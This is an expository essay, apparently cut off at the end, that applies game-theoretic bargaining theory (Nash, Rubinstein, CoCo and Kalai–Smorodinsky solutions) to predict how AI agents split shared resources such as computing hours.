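# What bargaining theory predicts about whose objective prevails among AI agents

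## What does it mean for one agent's objective to prevail in a bargain?

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties settle on one agreement when several would benefit them all but each party prefers a different one, as in wage talks and trade treaties. For years most economists held that the result depended on a vague "bargaining ability" that lay outside their models, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) instead derived a definite outcome from the parties' preferences and from what each would have without a deal. In the 1980s economists added time to the theory by modelling explicit offers, refusals and counter-offers. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) describe this work in their book *Bargaining and markets*.

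AI agents are software systems that choose and carry out actions towards some objective. They face the same problem whenever they serve different objectives and need to reach a common decision. For example, two firms' purchasing agents may haggle over a price, or two research agents may need the same machines.

### A hundred hours of computing time

Suppose two agents, A and B, must divide 100 hours on a computing cluster between two projects, and each values only the hours its own project gets. An agent's *objective* is what it tries to achieve through its choices. A's objective is to get as many hours as possible for project A. The mathematics is the same whether the objective is the agent's own or comes from a *principal*, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent bargains.

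Suppose the cluster stays locked until A and B agree, so each gets no hours while they negotiate and none if they never agree. This pair of payoffs, (0, 0), is the *disagreement point*. The *surplus* is what agreement adds to these payoffs, here all 100 hours. If the cluster's rules instead gave A 20 hours and B 10 without an agreement, the disagreement point would be (20, 10) and the surplus would be the remaining 70 hours.

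An *outside option* is an alternative that a party can take only by ending the talks for good. For example, A might be able to rent 30 hours from another provider, but only by giving up its claim on the cluster. A does not get those hours while it is still bargaining, so they are not part of the disagreement point.

An agreement is usually worth less to an agent the later it comes. Binmore and colleagues explain why this matters by citing the economist John Cross, who remarked that if the parties did not care when they agreed, they would not care whether they agreed at all. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it arrives one bargaining round later. With δ = 0.9, an agreement on 50 hours is worth 45 hours today if it comes one round from now, and 40.5 if it comes two rounds from now. An agent with a δ nearer to 1 is more patient.

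An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each agent, such that neither agent could do better by changing only its own. Almost any split can meet this condition. If A will hold out for 70 hours whatever happens, B can do no better than take 30, and the same reasoning supports a split of 95 to 5. Binmore and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which neither agent relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. Suppose B threatens to refuse anything under 90 hours, and A offers 60. If refusing would get B at most 50 hours a round later, worth 45 now, B would do better to accept, so A can ignore the threat.

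### Prevailing by degrees

One agent's objective rarely prevails outright. B has no reason to sign an agreement that gives A all 100 hours, even though that split wastes nothing. The theory predicts how far the agreement favors each agent, and it can favor an agent in three ways.

The simplest measure of whose objective prevails is each agent's share of something divisible. If agents A and B split 100 hours 70 to 30 and the disagreement point is (0, 0), A gets 70% of the surplus. An agent's share of the surplus can differ from its share of the total. If the disagreement point is (20, 10) and they split the hours 55 to 45, A gets more hours, but each agent has gained 35, so neither has out-bargained the other.

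Other agreements concern a joint plan. A and B might set up one scheduling program to run the cluster for a year and decide the order of jobs as requests come in. With no fixed set of hours to divide in advance, the agents can instead agree on a weight, which sets how large a loss to B's project the program should accept for a given gain to A's.

Some choices can't be divided or settled by a compromise. If the 100 hours come as a single block that only one project can use, the agents can draw lots, and a 70% chance of the block is worth 70 hours to A on average. Nash explicitly noted that a fair bargain might consist of a random draw to decide who gains. Alternatively, A can take the block and compensate B. If A pays B an amount that each agent values as much as 40 hours, the result is worth the same to both as a split of 60 to 40.

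### Why bargaining comes down to weights

We can describe all these forms by plotting each possible agreement as a point, with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. An agreement is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, if no alternative gives one agent more without giving the other less. The set of points is *convex* if the straight line between any two points in the set also lies in the set. Lotteries guarantee convexity, since a fair coin toss between two agreements has an expected payoff halfway between them.

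Now pick an efficient point. The available points form one convex region. The points that would be better for both agents form another, a quadrant with its corner at the chosen point. The two regions do not overlap, so a straight line through the chosen point separates them. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant. It therefore has the form

w·x + (1 − w)·y = constant,

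where x is A's payoff, y is B's, and w is a number between 0 and 1. No available point lies beyond the line. The efficient agreement thus achieves the highest value of w·x + (1 − w)·y that any agreement can reach. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove this for agents that act over many steps. Neither bargainer has to intend the sum. Any efficient deal looks as if someone had maximised it, and choosing among efficient deals amounts to choosing w.

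The argument fails without convexity. Suppose the cluster can run one project for 100 hours, or run both with switching losses that leave 40 hours each. If the agents cannot use lotteries, (40, 40) is efficient, but no weights select it, because for any w one of the two one-project agreements scores at least 50 and the even one scores 40. If they can toss a coin to choose the project, each agent gets 50 hours on average. Both prefer that to 40, so (40, 40) is no longer efficient.

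How precisely the weights can control the outcome depends on the shape of the frontier, the line of efficient points. If each agent's payoff is the square root of its project's hours, early hours help more than later ones, and the frontier is a quarter circle. The best plan for given weights then makes the ratio of hours equal to the square of the ratio of weights. Equal weights give each agent 50 hours, a weight of 0.6 on A gives A about 69, and a weight of two thirds on A gives A 80 and B 20.

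When payoffs are measured in hours, the frontier is a straight line and the weights are much less useful for choosing a division. Any w above one half gives A all the hours, any w below one half gives B all of them, and at exactly one half all divisions tie. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this among the limits of the approach, because on a flat stretch the weights identify only the stretch, and the parties still have to agree on a point along it.

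Weights are also meaningful only once the units of utility are fixed. Multiplying an agent's utility function (the numbers that represent its preferences) by a positive constant doesn't change its preferences. But if A's and B's payoffs are weighted equally in minutes, and B's are then converted to hours, B needs sixty times as much weight relative to A to keep the same tradeoff between them. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a bargain is even.

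### Agents that merge

For AI agents, the weighted sum could become the actual objective of a new AI. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, compared two AIs with two companies that can cooperate either by trading or by merging. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company must keep working to make its managers and staff serve its interests. AIs might avoid this further problem by jointly building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions, checking its design during construction, and handing over all their assets to it. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

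Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) described cases in which the simple version fails. Suppose one AI succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another only if at least 60% becomes staples. A successor that adds the two objectives will pursue whichever has the better chance. If paperclips would succeed with probability 99% and staples with 98%, it makes paperclips, and the staple AI, foreseeing this, refuses to merge. Adjusting the weights only makes the successor indifferent between the two. Both AIs could accept a coin toss, which gives each close to a 50% chance. The frontier is flat here too, and a lottery agreed in advance is the way to reach a point in the middle of it.

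Dai's second case involves differing beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 units, and trying a combination uses up 2 units. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its own, which is more than the 2 it would use up. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying one, and leave the safe shut. The two AIs would therefore choose not to merge if they knew this.

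In practice, the plan also needs objectives that both sides can read, verify and combine. Whatever objective a large neural network has sits somewhere in its billions of parameters, and nobody can yet extract it as a formula to average with another. Duties to a principal may also get in the way. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post on the same idea, points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not.

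### Weights that move

Critch's work addresses differing beliefs. In the central example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

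No fixed weighting produces this policy. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, the robot always gives her the cake; if it is below one third, Bob gets the cake; and in between, the robot cuts it in half. To get 27 for both, the weights have to change with what the robot sees. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient joint agent judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability those beliefs gave to the observations so far. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each, a red cake changes their weights to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one, which puts Alice's share of the weight above two thirds. A second, independent observation that Alice had also predicted at 90% and Bob at 10% would make the ratio 81 to 1.

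Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, says that the joint agent must favour the preferences of whoever had the more accurate beliefs. This follows from the two parties' wish to bet with each other rather than from any aim to reward good forecasting. As long as both would welcome some bet on a future observation, their plan is not yet efficient. If they hold the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, and the weights on their preferences stay fixed.

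So the objective that carries more weight when the agents sign may not carry more weight a year later. This result depends on a strong assumption that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen evidence that Alice had not, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him, and Critch suggests that she might concede some weight in exchange for the information. The rule also does not determine the starting weights. It does not account for what each party could get without the other, so a plan that satisfies it may still leave one of them worse off than having no deal.

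### What the theory takes for granted

The bets also depend on enforcement, because Bob has a strong incentive to break the contract after a red cake. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) assumes that the parties can enforce whatever joint plan they agree on. For AI agents, enforcement might come from a contract between their principals or from software that releases the hours automatically. Without enforcement, a promised split is a poor predictor of the actual split.

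The theory also requires consistent preferences. An agent that prefers 60 hours to 50, and 50 to 40, must prefer 60 to 40, and it must be able to rank lotteries as well as certain outcomes. If an agent's ranking changes with the wording of the offer, it has no fixed objective that could prevail. Nash also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Later models relax the assumption of full information. The theory mostly leaves out bargaining skill. Binmore and colleagues leave the question of how to bargain better to psychology, and they also set aside how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

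That second exclusion matters a lot for AI agents because someone often has authority over them. If one firm runs both A and B, a human supervisor or a controlling program can assign the hours. The split then reflects that authority's priorities, and the agents' patience or alternatives affect it only if the authority chooses to consider them. The theory can still handle an operator who steps in only after the talks fail. If both agents know that the operator will then impose 60 hours to 40, those numbers become their disagreement point. Since that split already uses all 100 hours, the only surplus left to bargain over is the time the agents would save by settling early.

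## How much does an agent's fallback shape the split?

When agents A and B divide their 100 hours of computing time, every split that uses all the hours is efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't determine who gets more. In Nash's theory, each agent's *fallback* (its payoff at the disagreement point) and the shape of its preferences determine a single split.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash wanted to know what the opportunity to bargain is worth to each party. He described a bargaining problem by the set of payoff pairs that the parties can reach together, lotteries included, and the pair that they get without cooperating. A *solution* is a rule that picks one payoff pair for every such problem. Nash did not model the haggling. He listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, which Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, summarises as four axioms:

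- *Efficiency:* no other available agreement is better for both parties.
- *Symmetry:* if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same payoff.
- *Scale invariance:* changing the units of an agent's utility does not change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged.

Nash read the symmetry axiom as an assumption of equal bargaining skill. He defended the independence axiom by arguing that two parties who would settle on a certain deal should be willing to promise beforehand to ignore some of the other possible deals.

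Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. If a and b are the fallbacks of A and B, the rule picks the agreement (x, y) that gives the largest value of

(x − a) · (y − b),

the product of the two agents' gains.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains, and rescales the utilities so that both fallbacks are 0 and this agreement gives each agent 1. No available agreement can have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the agents could mix a small chance of it with the (1, 1) agreement, and the product of their expected payoffs would exceed 1. All the available points therefore fit inside a large square that has one side on the line x + y = 2 and is symmetric between the two agents. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points leaves (1, 1) in place, so by independence it is still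 the choice. By scale invariance, the same agreement is chosen under the original utilities.

Real agents may not meet the efficiency condition. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) describes outcomes in AI negotiation research as concentrated well below the efficient frontier. If agents leave value unclaimed, Nash's formula overstates what they get in total, though it could still correctly predict which one does better.

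### Half an hour for every hour

If each agent's payoff equals its hours and both fallbacks are 0, the product of their payoffs, x · (100 − x), is largest at x = 50, so the agents split the hours evenly.

Now suppose the cluster's rules give A 30 hours and B none until the two agree. The product becomes (x − 30) · (100 − x). It peaks at 1,225 when A gets 65 hours and B gets 35, compared with 1,200 when A gets 60 or 70. Each agent receives its fallback plus half of the 70-hour surplus.

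For any fallbacks a and b in this example, A's share is 50 + (a − b)/2. Each hour added to A's fallback or taken from B's therefore adds half an hour to A's share. Whoever writes the default rules can decide most of the outcome without joining the talks. If the operator's default gave A 80 hours and B none, A would get 90. The formula applies to hours that A has while the talks continue. An outside option, which A can take only by leaving, acts more like a minimum for its share.

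The even split of the surplus comes from the symmetry axiom. Economists often drop that axiom and maximise a weighted product instead,

(x − a)^α · (y − b)^(1 − α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for A's bargaining power. When payoffs equal hours, A gets its fallback plus a fraction α of the surplus. With fallbacks of 30 and 0 and α = 0.7, A gets 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79 hours. This *weighted* or *asymmetric* Nash solution is a prediction only if something fixes α in advance, since otherwise some α will fit any split of the surplus. In models with explicit offers, the parties' relative patience fixes it.

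### Caring more and wanting more

If A's designers multiply its utility by ten, A's fallback rises from 30 to 300 and the product becomes (10x − 300) · (100 − x). This is ten times the old product at every split, so its peak is still at 65 hours. A has the same preferences as before, so it has no new way to put pressure on B.

Nash's own example shows that we can't judge who did better by comparing utility gains. Bill and Jack barter without money, and in Nash's solution Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but nothing relates Bill's units to Jack's. If the two could also pay each other, and valued money equally at the margin, Nash's solution would give them equal profits.

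Some rules depend on the units used to measure utility. One is the *egalitarian* solution, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible (Kalai and Kalai, 2011, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*). With fallbacks of 0, multiplying A's utility by ten would cut its share to about 9 hours, since those hours would then count as about 91 units, the same number B gets from its 91 hours. An agent under that rule would get more hours by understating how much it values them.

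The shape of an agent's utility matters much more than its scale. Suppose that A's payoff is the square root of its hours, B's payoff equals its hours, and both fallbacks are 0. If A gets x hours, the product √x · (100 − x) is largest when A gets 33 hours and B gets 67. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates the same proportions for a pie of size one. At an even split, one more hour would raise B's payoff by 2% but A's by only about 1%. B would therefore accept up to about a 2% risk of losing everything to get that hour, while A would accept only half that risk. Economists call A *risk averse*. The flatter A's utility, the less it gets. With a cube root in place of the square root, A gets 25 hours.

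Nash's solution also determines the weights in a joint plan. The ratio of A's weight to B's equals the ratio of B's gain to A's gain. In the square-root example, A gains 5.8 units and B gains 66.7, so A's objective carries 92% of the weight, even though A gets a third of the hours. If two AIs plan to merge, this rule gives them their starting weights, which efficiency alone does not determine.

### Objectives that level off

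An AI agent told to process as much data as possible may value its thousandth hour as highly as its first. An agent told to finish a fixed batch of jobs has a *satiable* objective, so it gains nothing from more hours than the jobs require.

Suppose A can use only 40 of the 100 hours and values each of them equally. The Nash product rises until A has all 40, so A gets everything it wanted and B gets the other 60. If A could use 60 hours, each would get 50, just as they would without the limit, because the limit would only remove agreements that the two would not have chosen. So when resources are plentiful compared with its needs, a satiable agent may fully achieve its objective while an insatiable rival takes most of the total. An agent whose returns diminish but never reach zero does less well. In the square-root example, A ends with 58% of the payoff it would get from all 100 hours, and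 B with 67%.

In this model, a designer who gives an agent diminishing returns to make it more cautious therefore also makes it a weaker bargainer. Principals have an incentive to do the opposite. A firm whose real returns follow a square root could send an agent that values every hour equally, and get 50 hours instead of 33. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne cites several earlier results showing that a party in Nash's framework gains by pretending to be less risk averse than it is.

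Rasmusen also finds a penalty for risk aversion in a simple model of the haggling itself. Two players each choose how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes the talks more likely to collapse. In one example, a player's share is its toughness divided by the total, and the chance of collapse is the total divided by 12. Both players choose a toughness of 3, which gives an even split and a 50% chance of collapse, though other versions of the model bring that chance close to zero. A player with a larger share would have more to lose from a collapse and so less reason to be tough. For the same reason, a more risk-averse player ends up with less.

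Osborne's own model can give the opposite result. Two parties make incompatible demands, and each must then either give in or wait for the other to do so. Waiting wastes output. If all bargainers come from one population, a party gains when its potential opponents become more risk averse, as in Nash's model, but it loses if the two sides come from separate populations. In equilibrium each side must give in just often enough to keep the other willing to wait, and a more risk-averse opponent needs a better chance of a concession before it will wait.

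Osborne also notes that Nash's formula can favour the more cautious party when agreements are gambles. If a deal might leave A worse off than no deal, a more risk-averse A needs better terms before it will sign. The 33 to 67 split is a prediction about dividing something certain under the threat of losing it, so it doesn't show that caution weakens an agent in every negotiation.

### Fallbacks as weapons

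In these examples the cluster's rules set the fallbacks. In 1953, Nash extended the theory to parties who can set their own fallbacks by making threats. Each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, from which the parties reach the Nash solution. Each party foresees this, so it chooses its threat for the effect on the final deal.

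Suppose A can disrupt B's other work, in which case B would lose the equivalent of 20 hours and A the equivalent of 5. If A threatens this and B has no threat of its own, the fallbacks are −5 for A and −20 for B. Agreement now avoids 25 hours of losses and yields 100 hours, so the surplus is 125 and each agent gains 62.5 over its fallback. A ends with 57.5 hours and B with 42.5, so the threat shifts 7.5 hours from B to A even though A never carries it out.

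A threat that would take h hours from B and c hours from A gives A an extra (h − c)/2, so it benefits A whenever it would hurt B more than A. If B acquires the same weapon, both fallbacks fall to −25 and the split returns to 50/50. But suppose that building the weapon takes the equivalent of 4 hours. Each agent still does better by building it, whatever the other does. Building it raises an agent's net result from 50 to 53.5 if the other is unarmed, and from 42.5 to 46 if the other is armed. So both build it, and both end with 46 instead of 50.

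Nash assumes that A would carry out its threat if the talks failed, even though A would then lose 5 hours and gain nothing. A therefore has a commitment problem, because B may not believe the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

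### The CoCo value

When the parties can pay each other, the threat calculation has a simple form, which Kalai and Kalai call the cooperative-competitive or *CoCo* value. They split any two-player game into a team game, in which both players receive the average of their payoffs, and a zero-sum game, in which each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. A player's CoCo value is the highest payoff available in the team game plus what the player can guarantee in the zero-sum game.

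In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers a day and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most together, $680, if the first vendor took the beach and the second the airport, so the team game is worth $340 to each. The zero-sum game is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second. The CoCo values are therefore $440 and $240, which the vendors can reach if the first pays the second $160 of the $600 it earns at the beach.

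For A and B, the team game is worth 50 hours each and the zero-sum game is worth 7.5 to A, so the CoCo value again gives A 57.5 hours and B 42.5. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major variable-threat solutions coincide when utility is transferable. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) finds a similar link for bargaining problems without threats, where an axiom based on the same decomposition singles out Nash's solution among those that respect changes of scale.

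The CoCo value therefore doesn't change who gains from a threat. Agents can calculate it quickly and justify it from axioms. One axiom is that an extra strategy must never lower a player's value. Kalai and Kalai argue that an arbiter should not punish players for revealing more options, since more options can raise the total payoff. Agents that can pay each other, measure their payoffs in money and sign binding contracts might adopt the CoCo value to save bargaining time, though an agent with few ways to do harm has less reason to agree.

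### Fallbacks that nobody chooses out of spite

The main objection to the CoCo value, which the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor sets out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, is that it gives everyone a reason to invent ever nastier ways to hurt others purely to improve their bargaining position. If an agent gains an option that means nothing to it but that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule awards the agent $500. This is an objection to building the rule into agents, but the rule may still correctly predict how agents who give in to threats will behave.

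Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom about extra strategies. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because a sensible opponent swerves. If that driver gets a wheel, and with it the option to swerve, the opponent can start asking for a turn at going straight. A person might reasonably make way for someone who can't swerve and still refuse to make concessions to someone who chose to be dangerous.

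Diffractor's proposed fix keeps the even split of the surplus but restricts the fallbacks. Each agent's fallback action must be its best response to the other's if the talks fail, regardless of its effect on the bargain. The agents may coordinate these actions through a shared random signal, which makes the fallback a *correlated equilibrium*. A would lose 5 hours by disrupting B's work and gain nothing, so it would not do this after the talks failed. The fallbacks return to 0 and 0, and A loses its extra 7.5 hours.

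Harm that serves an agent's own objective still counts toward the fallbacks. If disrupting B's work gained A 5 hours instead of losing it 5, the fallbacks would be 5 and −20 and A would get 62.5. The change is abrupt, since A gets 50 hours if the disruption leaves it slightly worse off but about 60 if it leaves it slightly better off. An owner could gain those 10 hours by training an agent to take slight satisfaction in retaliation. One commenter on the proposal similarly argues that it gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. The commenter also questions the restriction itself, arguing that an agent free to choose its whole policy in advance could choose to carry out its threats because being that kind of agent benefits it.

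Diffractor presents the idea as incomplete. A game can have many correlated equilibria, and the agents would have to agree on which one to use as the fallback. With more than two agents, it is also unclear how to define what each coalition could achieve.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derive a different solution from a different set of four axioms. They object that under Nash's rule, an agent can end up worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose A and B can choose a plan worth 100 to one of them and 0 to the other, a shared plan worth 75 to each, or any lottery over these. If both agents' fallbacks are worth 0, Nash's solution is the shared plan. Then a new plan worth 100 to A and 70 to B becomes available. For any given payoff to A, B could now get at least as much as before, and usually more.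 Yet Nash's solution switches to the new plan, which lowers B's payoff from 75 to 70.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could make without pushing the other below its fallback. In this example, both would get about 77. The table compares A's hours under the two rules when B values all hours equally.

| Situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
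|---|---|---|
| A values all hours equally; fallbacks 0 and 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A values all hours equally; fallbacks 30 and 0 | 65 | 65 |
| A's payoff is the square root of its hours; fallbacks 0 and 0 | 33 | 38 |
| A can use only 60 hours; fallbacks 0 and 0 | 50 | 37.5 |
| A can use only 40 hours; fallbacks 0 and 0 | 40 | 29 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives more to an agent with smoothly diminishing returns and less to one with a fixed need. It gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and a fixed need keeps that gain low. The rule is scale-invariant, though Garrido-Merchán says it is not. Multiplying A's utility by ten also multiplies A's largest possible gain by ten, so the fraction stays the same. The rule doesn't protect against threats either. If the agents can pay each other, A gets the same 57.5 hours as under Nash's rule.

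Self-interested agents will disagree about which rule to use. The square-root agent would argue for Kalai–Smorodinsky and its rival for Nash, as would the agent that needs 40 hours. Choosing a rule during the talks then amounts to choosing the split. Agents might agree more easily before they know which side they will be on. In the arms race, for example, a rule that ignored costly threats would save each agent the 4 hours it spends on a weapon. But an agent that already has the weapon would lose by agreeing to the rule. Refusing to give in also works for B only if it can bear the 20-hour loss should A carry out its threat.

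Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norms a society can most easily sustain when its members can break them at a cost. The easiest to sustain can be Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal division of money, depending on what an agent can impose on others and at what cost.

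## How much does the more patient agent gain?

Nash's solution leaves out time. In the simplest case it splits the 100 hours evenly between agents A and B, even if A could wait for months and B needs an answer today. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved a bargaining game in which the only pressure on either side is what it loses by waiting. Binmore and colleagues explain that the split in that game depends entirely on how patient the two parties are.

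### The alternating-offers game

In the first round, A proposes a split of the hours. If B accepts, the game ends. If B refuses, it makes its own proposal in the next round, and the two keep alternating until one accepts. Neither agent is bound by its past offers. Each knows the other's preferences. If they never agree, both get nothing. Let δ₁ be A's discount factor and δ₂ be B's.

The rules set no last round. If they did, the agent proposing in that round could demand almost everything, and both agents would reason backwards from there. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) set out the model in their textbook chapter *Bargaining Games*. They recommend an open-ended game whenever the parties expect another chance after each round, even if they can't go on forever.

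Suppose that A demands a share x for itself whenever it proposes, that B demands a share y for itself whenever it proposes, and that each accepts the other's demand. If B refuses A's offer, B gets y one round later, which is worth δ₂ · y now. A must therefore leave B at least that much and has no reason to leave more. The same reasoning applies when B proposes. This gives two conditions:

1 − x = δ₂ · y

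1 − y = δ₁ · x

Each condition makes the responder indifferent between accepting and waiting a round to make its own proposal. The second condition gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting this into the first gives 1 − x = δ₂ − δ₁δ₂x. Collecting the terms in x then gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.7, A gets 0.3/0.37 of the 100 hours, or 81, and B gets 19. If B were proposing, it would demand 27 and leave A 73. Neither agent can do better by deviating. If B refuses the 19 hours, it gets 27 a round later, worth 19 now. If A demands 85 instead of 81, B refuses, and A gets 73 a round later, worth 66 now.

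### Why there is only one equilibrium

These strategies form the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even when an agent's offers can depend on everything that has happened so far. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof of this, which sets upper and lower bounds on the share each agent can get in equilibrium and shows that the two bounds are equal.

Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. A can never get more than 100 hours. If A refuses an offer from B, it can get at most 100 hours a round later, worth 90 now, so it must accept anything above 90. That guarantees B 10 hours whenever it proposes. B can therefore refuse A's opening offer and get 10 hours a round later, worth 9 now, so A can't get more than 91. Repeating the argument with 91 as A's maximum lowers it to 83.7, then 77.8, and so on toward 52.6.

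The same argument also sets a minimum for A. A can never get less than 0, so the most B can get by refusing is 100 hours later, which is worth 90 now. B must therefore accept anything above 90, which guarantees A 10 hours. Repeating the steps raises the guarantee to 18.1, then 24.7, and eventually 52.6. This equals A's maximum, so only one result is possible.

### Why the agents settle at once

In this equilibrium B accepts the first offer. If both discount factors are 0.9, a delay of one round would reduce the value of 100 hours to 90. A can offer B exactly what B would get by waiting and keep the 10 hours' worth of value that the delay would destroy. A gets 52.6 hours now, compared with 42.6 hours' worth if it made an offer that B refused.

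A offers B 47.4 hours only because B would do better to refuse anything less. B accepts this first offer, so the model predicts immediate agreement. Long talks between two agents are therefore a sign that one of the model's assumptions has failed, for example that each agent knows how patient the other is.

### Patience and the first offer

The table shows A's share for several pairs of discount factors, depending on who makes the first proposal.

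| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | A's share if A proposes first | A's share if B proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 81% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% | 6% |

Patience has a large effect. In the second row, A loses 10% of a payoff's value each round and B loses 30%, so A gets about three quarters of the hours or slightly more. A can get a large share without being very patient, as long as B is much less patient.

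Proposing first always helps, because the responder would lose value by waiting to make its own proposal. If A responds to the first proposal instead of making it, A's share is multiplied by δ₁, so the advantage of proposing first is proportionally larger for an impatient agent. In the last row, proposing first more than doubles A's share, but only to 16%.

An agent's discount factor measures its patience only in combination with its utility function. Suppose A's payoff is the square root of the hours it receives and its discount factor is 0.9. Squaring A's payoffs doesn't change how it ranks earlier and later agreements, but the payoff becomes the number of hours and the discount factor becomes 0.81. A therefore bargains like an agent that values every hour equally and loses 19% of the payoff's value with each round of delay. For this reason, *Bargaining Games* compares agents' patience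 by the earlier, smaller payoff each would accept in place of a later one. By that standard, a party never gains from being more impatient.

### When offers come quickly

Software agents may exchange offers within seconds, which makes each round of delay very cheap. To see what happens as rounds get shorter, we need a measure of patience that doesn't depend on their length. The *discount rate*, written r, is the speed at which a payoff loses value per unit of time. If a round lasts a short time t, an agent with rate r loses about a fraction rt of its payoff per round. The first proposer's share is then approximately

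r₂t / (r₁t + r₂t) = r₂ / (r₁ + r₂).

The length of a round has little effect on the split when rounds are short. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and A's discount rate is 1% per day while B's is 4%. If a round lasts ten days, A gets 84 hours by proposing first and 76 by responding first. If a round lasts one day, it gets 80.4 or 79.6. If a round lasts a minute, A gets about 80 hours either way, and proposing first adds only about two seconds.

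At the predicted split, a delay hurts both agents equally. With one more day of talks, A would lose 1% of its 80 hours and B would lose 4% of its 20 hours, which is 0.8 hours each. If B had more than 20 hours, it would lose more from a delay than A would, and A could use that difference to demand a better deal.

The predicted split depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates were a thousand times smaller, a full year of talks would reduce A's payoff by about 0.4% and B's by about 1.5%, but the predicted split would still be 80 to 20. So even an agent that loses almost nothing from delay gets only a fifth of the hours if its opponent is four times as patient.

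Binmore and colleagues give two reasons to focus on rapid offers. The first proposer's advantage disappears, so the prediction no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of who begins. The model also becomes more realistic, because an agent that has just refused an offer has no reason to wait long before making its own.

### Who gets to propose

The advantage of going first disappears only because the agents take equal turns. Suppose A makes two proposals for each one that B makes. With discount factors of 0.9, the same kind of calculation gives A 70 hours when it makes the first of its two proposals. As the rounds get shorter, A's share falls only to two thirds, even though the agents are equally patient.

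*Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) shows that in the extreme case where A makes all the proposals, A takes everything, even if it is much less patient than B. If B refuses, it only gets another proposal from A, so it has no good alternative to accepting. *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures* (Mao, 2015) proves that any fixed order of proposers leads to a unique split, and that if the two discount factors add up to at least 1, every efficient split is the result of some order. In that case, whoever designs the negotiation protocol can cancel out any difference in patience by choosing the order.

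The gain from patience also depends on how the agents make offers. If both propose simultaneously in each round and settle only when their proposals are compatible, every efficient split is an equilibrium, because neither can make the other choose between a deal now and a better one later. In *Walrasian Bargaining*, Yildiz studies agents who trade goods. The proposer names a price, and the responder chooses how much to trade at that price or refuses. Under certain conditions, as the agents become very patient, the outcome approaches the price and quantities of a competitive market. If the proposer sets an extreme price, the responder trades less, so the more patient agent can't take most of the surplus.

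These results limit the formula to agents that take turns making offers and can propose any split. The formula does not apply on a platform where only sellers make offers or where buyers choose quantities.

### The link to Nash's solution

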